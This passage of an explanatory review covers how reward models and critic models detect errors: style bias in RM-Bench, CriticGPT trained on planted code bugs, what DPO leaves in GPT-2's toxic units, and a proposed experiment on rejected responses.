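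Earlier benchmarks often compared a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues took most of their chosen and rejected answers from the same model, GPT-4o. They had it insert factual errors into good answers to general questions. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect attempt. They then produced each answer in three styles, from a short summary to a detailed answer with headings and lists, and compared every combination of styles.

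| Reward model | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but style alone could change its accuracy by more than 40 points. On mathematics, it picked the correct answer only 28.4% of the time when the wrong one was more elaborate. A model that couldn't detect the errors would score about 50%, so the style must have biased it toward the wrong answers.

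The type of failure also mattered. Across all styles, Skywork's model scored 95.7% on safety, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Safety pairs are easy to tell apart because one answer typically refuses the request and the other complies, while an incorrect program may look just like a correct one. These scores are from 2024 reward models and may not reflect how current ones perform.

Liu and colleagues also compared implicit and explicit rewards from 13-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The implicit reward scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench with all four training datasets, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. The results may differ because mathematics and code make up half of RM-Bench's average, and Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward stronger in those two areas after training on chat. When Liu and colleagues left out the reference model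 and used probabilities alone, the implicit reward scored lower than the explicit one with every dataset. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a response's raw probability is a poor guide to its quality.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

A score doesn't show what a judge has noticed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write down what was wrong with a program.

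Most of the programs used to train the critic contained bugs that people had planted. Contractors added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The buggy program was therefore part of the prompt, and training favoured or disfavoured critiques of it.

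Planted bugs tend to be more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot. McAleese and colleagues therefore also tested CriticGPT on natural mistakes in ChatGPT's code that a contractor had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to human critiques 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to ChatGPT's 63% of the time.

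Some of that success came from searching through many possible critiques for a good one. McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT without the search to a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing power. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms. A model can therefore learn to find natural bugs from planted ones, as FactCC learned from artificial errors to find natural ones in some news summaries.

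The planted bugs also seem to have been necessary. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often about which critique was better when nobody had told them where the bug was. If so, planting a bug helps largely because it makes the labels reliable, and the subtlety of the bug may matter less.

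But without the search, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of the standard ChatGPT, which had trained with more computing power. Searching for longer critiques recovered some of what it missed, but also produced more reports of bugs that did not exist.

The critic's skill transferred somewhat beyond code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to programming. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two percentages aren't quite comparable,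 because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged.

A model that fails a yes-or-no test of detection may still be able to find the error when it has to explain what is wrong. In the same project, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

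In an experiment with difficult competition problems, an early critic didn't significantly help contractors choose the correct program from a pair. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that would fool people. The critic had only one attempt and couldn't spot the mistakes either.

### What DPO leaves in place

Another approach is to compare a model's internals before and after DPO, as Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did for toxic language in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

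Researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to label comments as toxic or harmless from GPT-2 medium's hidden states. The probe was 94% accurate. The model had not yet had any preference training, so pretraining alone had given it most of the information needed to recognize toxic text.

They then searched for the parts of the model that produce such text. In each layer, a block of 4,096 units adds the following to the model's current hidden state x:

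Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each unit has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and f is a fixed function that is close to zero unless the key matches the hidden state. When it matches, the unit adds its value vector, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found units whose value vectors promote insults and swear words.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones. Training cut the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke it. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, so that it matched the toxic units' keys less often, while the toxic value vectors hardly changed. When they made the keys of just seven toxic units ten times larger, the score went back up to 0.458.

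DPO had therefore taught this model to avoid a behaviour it could still produce. The changes were small, which suggests that the information the probe used was still there too. But the 94% figure comes from the model before DPO, so it can't show whether training made toxic text easier or harder for the model to recognise.

The rejected responses were also an unusually easy case. Lee and colleagues generated them by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text, so DPO trained against a quality the model already represented clearly. A model that often writes "96 − 59 = 47" may have no such clear internal signal that the answer is wrong. Without one, DPO might have to improve the subtraction itself, or might only make particular numbers less likely.

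### Changing only the rejected responses

None of these experiments measures how detection changes when only the rejected responses vary, from obviously bad to subtly bad. Cai and colleagues' programming datasets, which range from gibberish to the student model's own failed programs, would be a good starting point. Researchers could train a separate copy of the same model on each dataset, and fine-tune another copy on the chosen responses alone to see how much of any improvement in detection came from seeing good programs.

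Each copy would then review programs it hadn't seen, half of them correct. The faulty programs should include both errors like those in the near misses and errors of other kinds. Correct and faulty programs should be matched for length and style. Rewording some of the programs would also help, since Razin and colleagues' implicit judges failed badly on paraphrases.

The test must also count false alarms. Suppose a model reviews 100 correct programs and 100 faulty ones. Before training, it flags 60 of the faulty programs and 10 of the correct ones. Afterwards, it flags 75 and 30. The model now flags more programs of both kinds, but its accuracy has fallen from 75% to 72.5%, so it has not become better at telling them apart.

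Comparing the copies after equal training time could also be misleading, because a model stops learning from gibberish much sooner than from near misses. Researchers could therefore compare them at several points in training, including points where both write the same number of faulty programs. If the copy trained on near misses were still the better reviewer at those points, its advantage would have to come from something other than writing better code.
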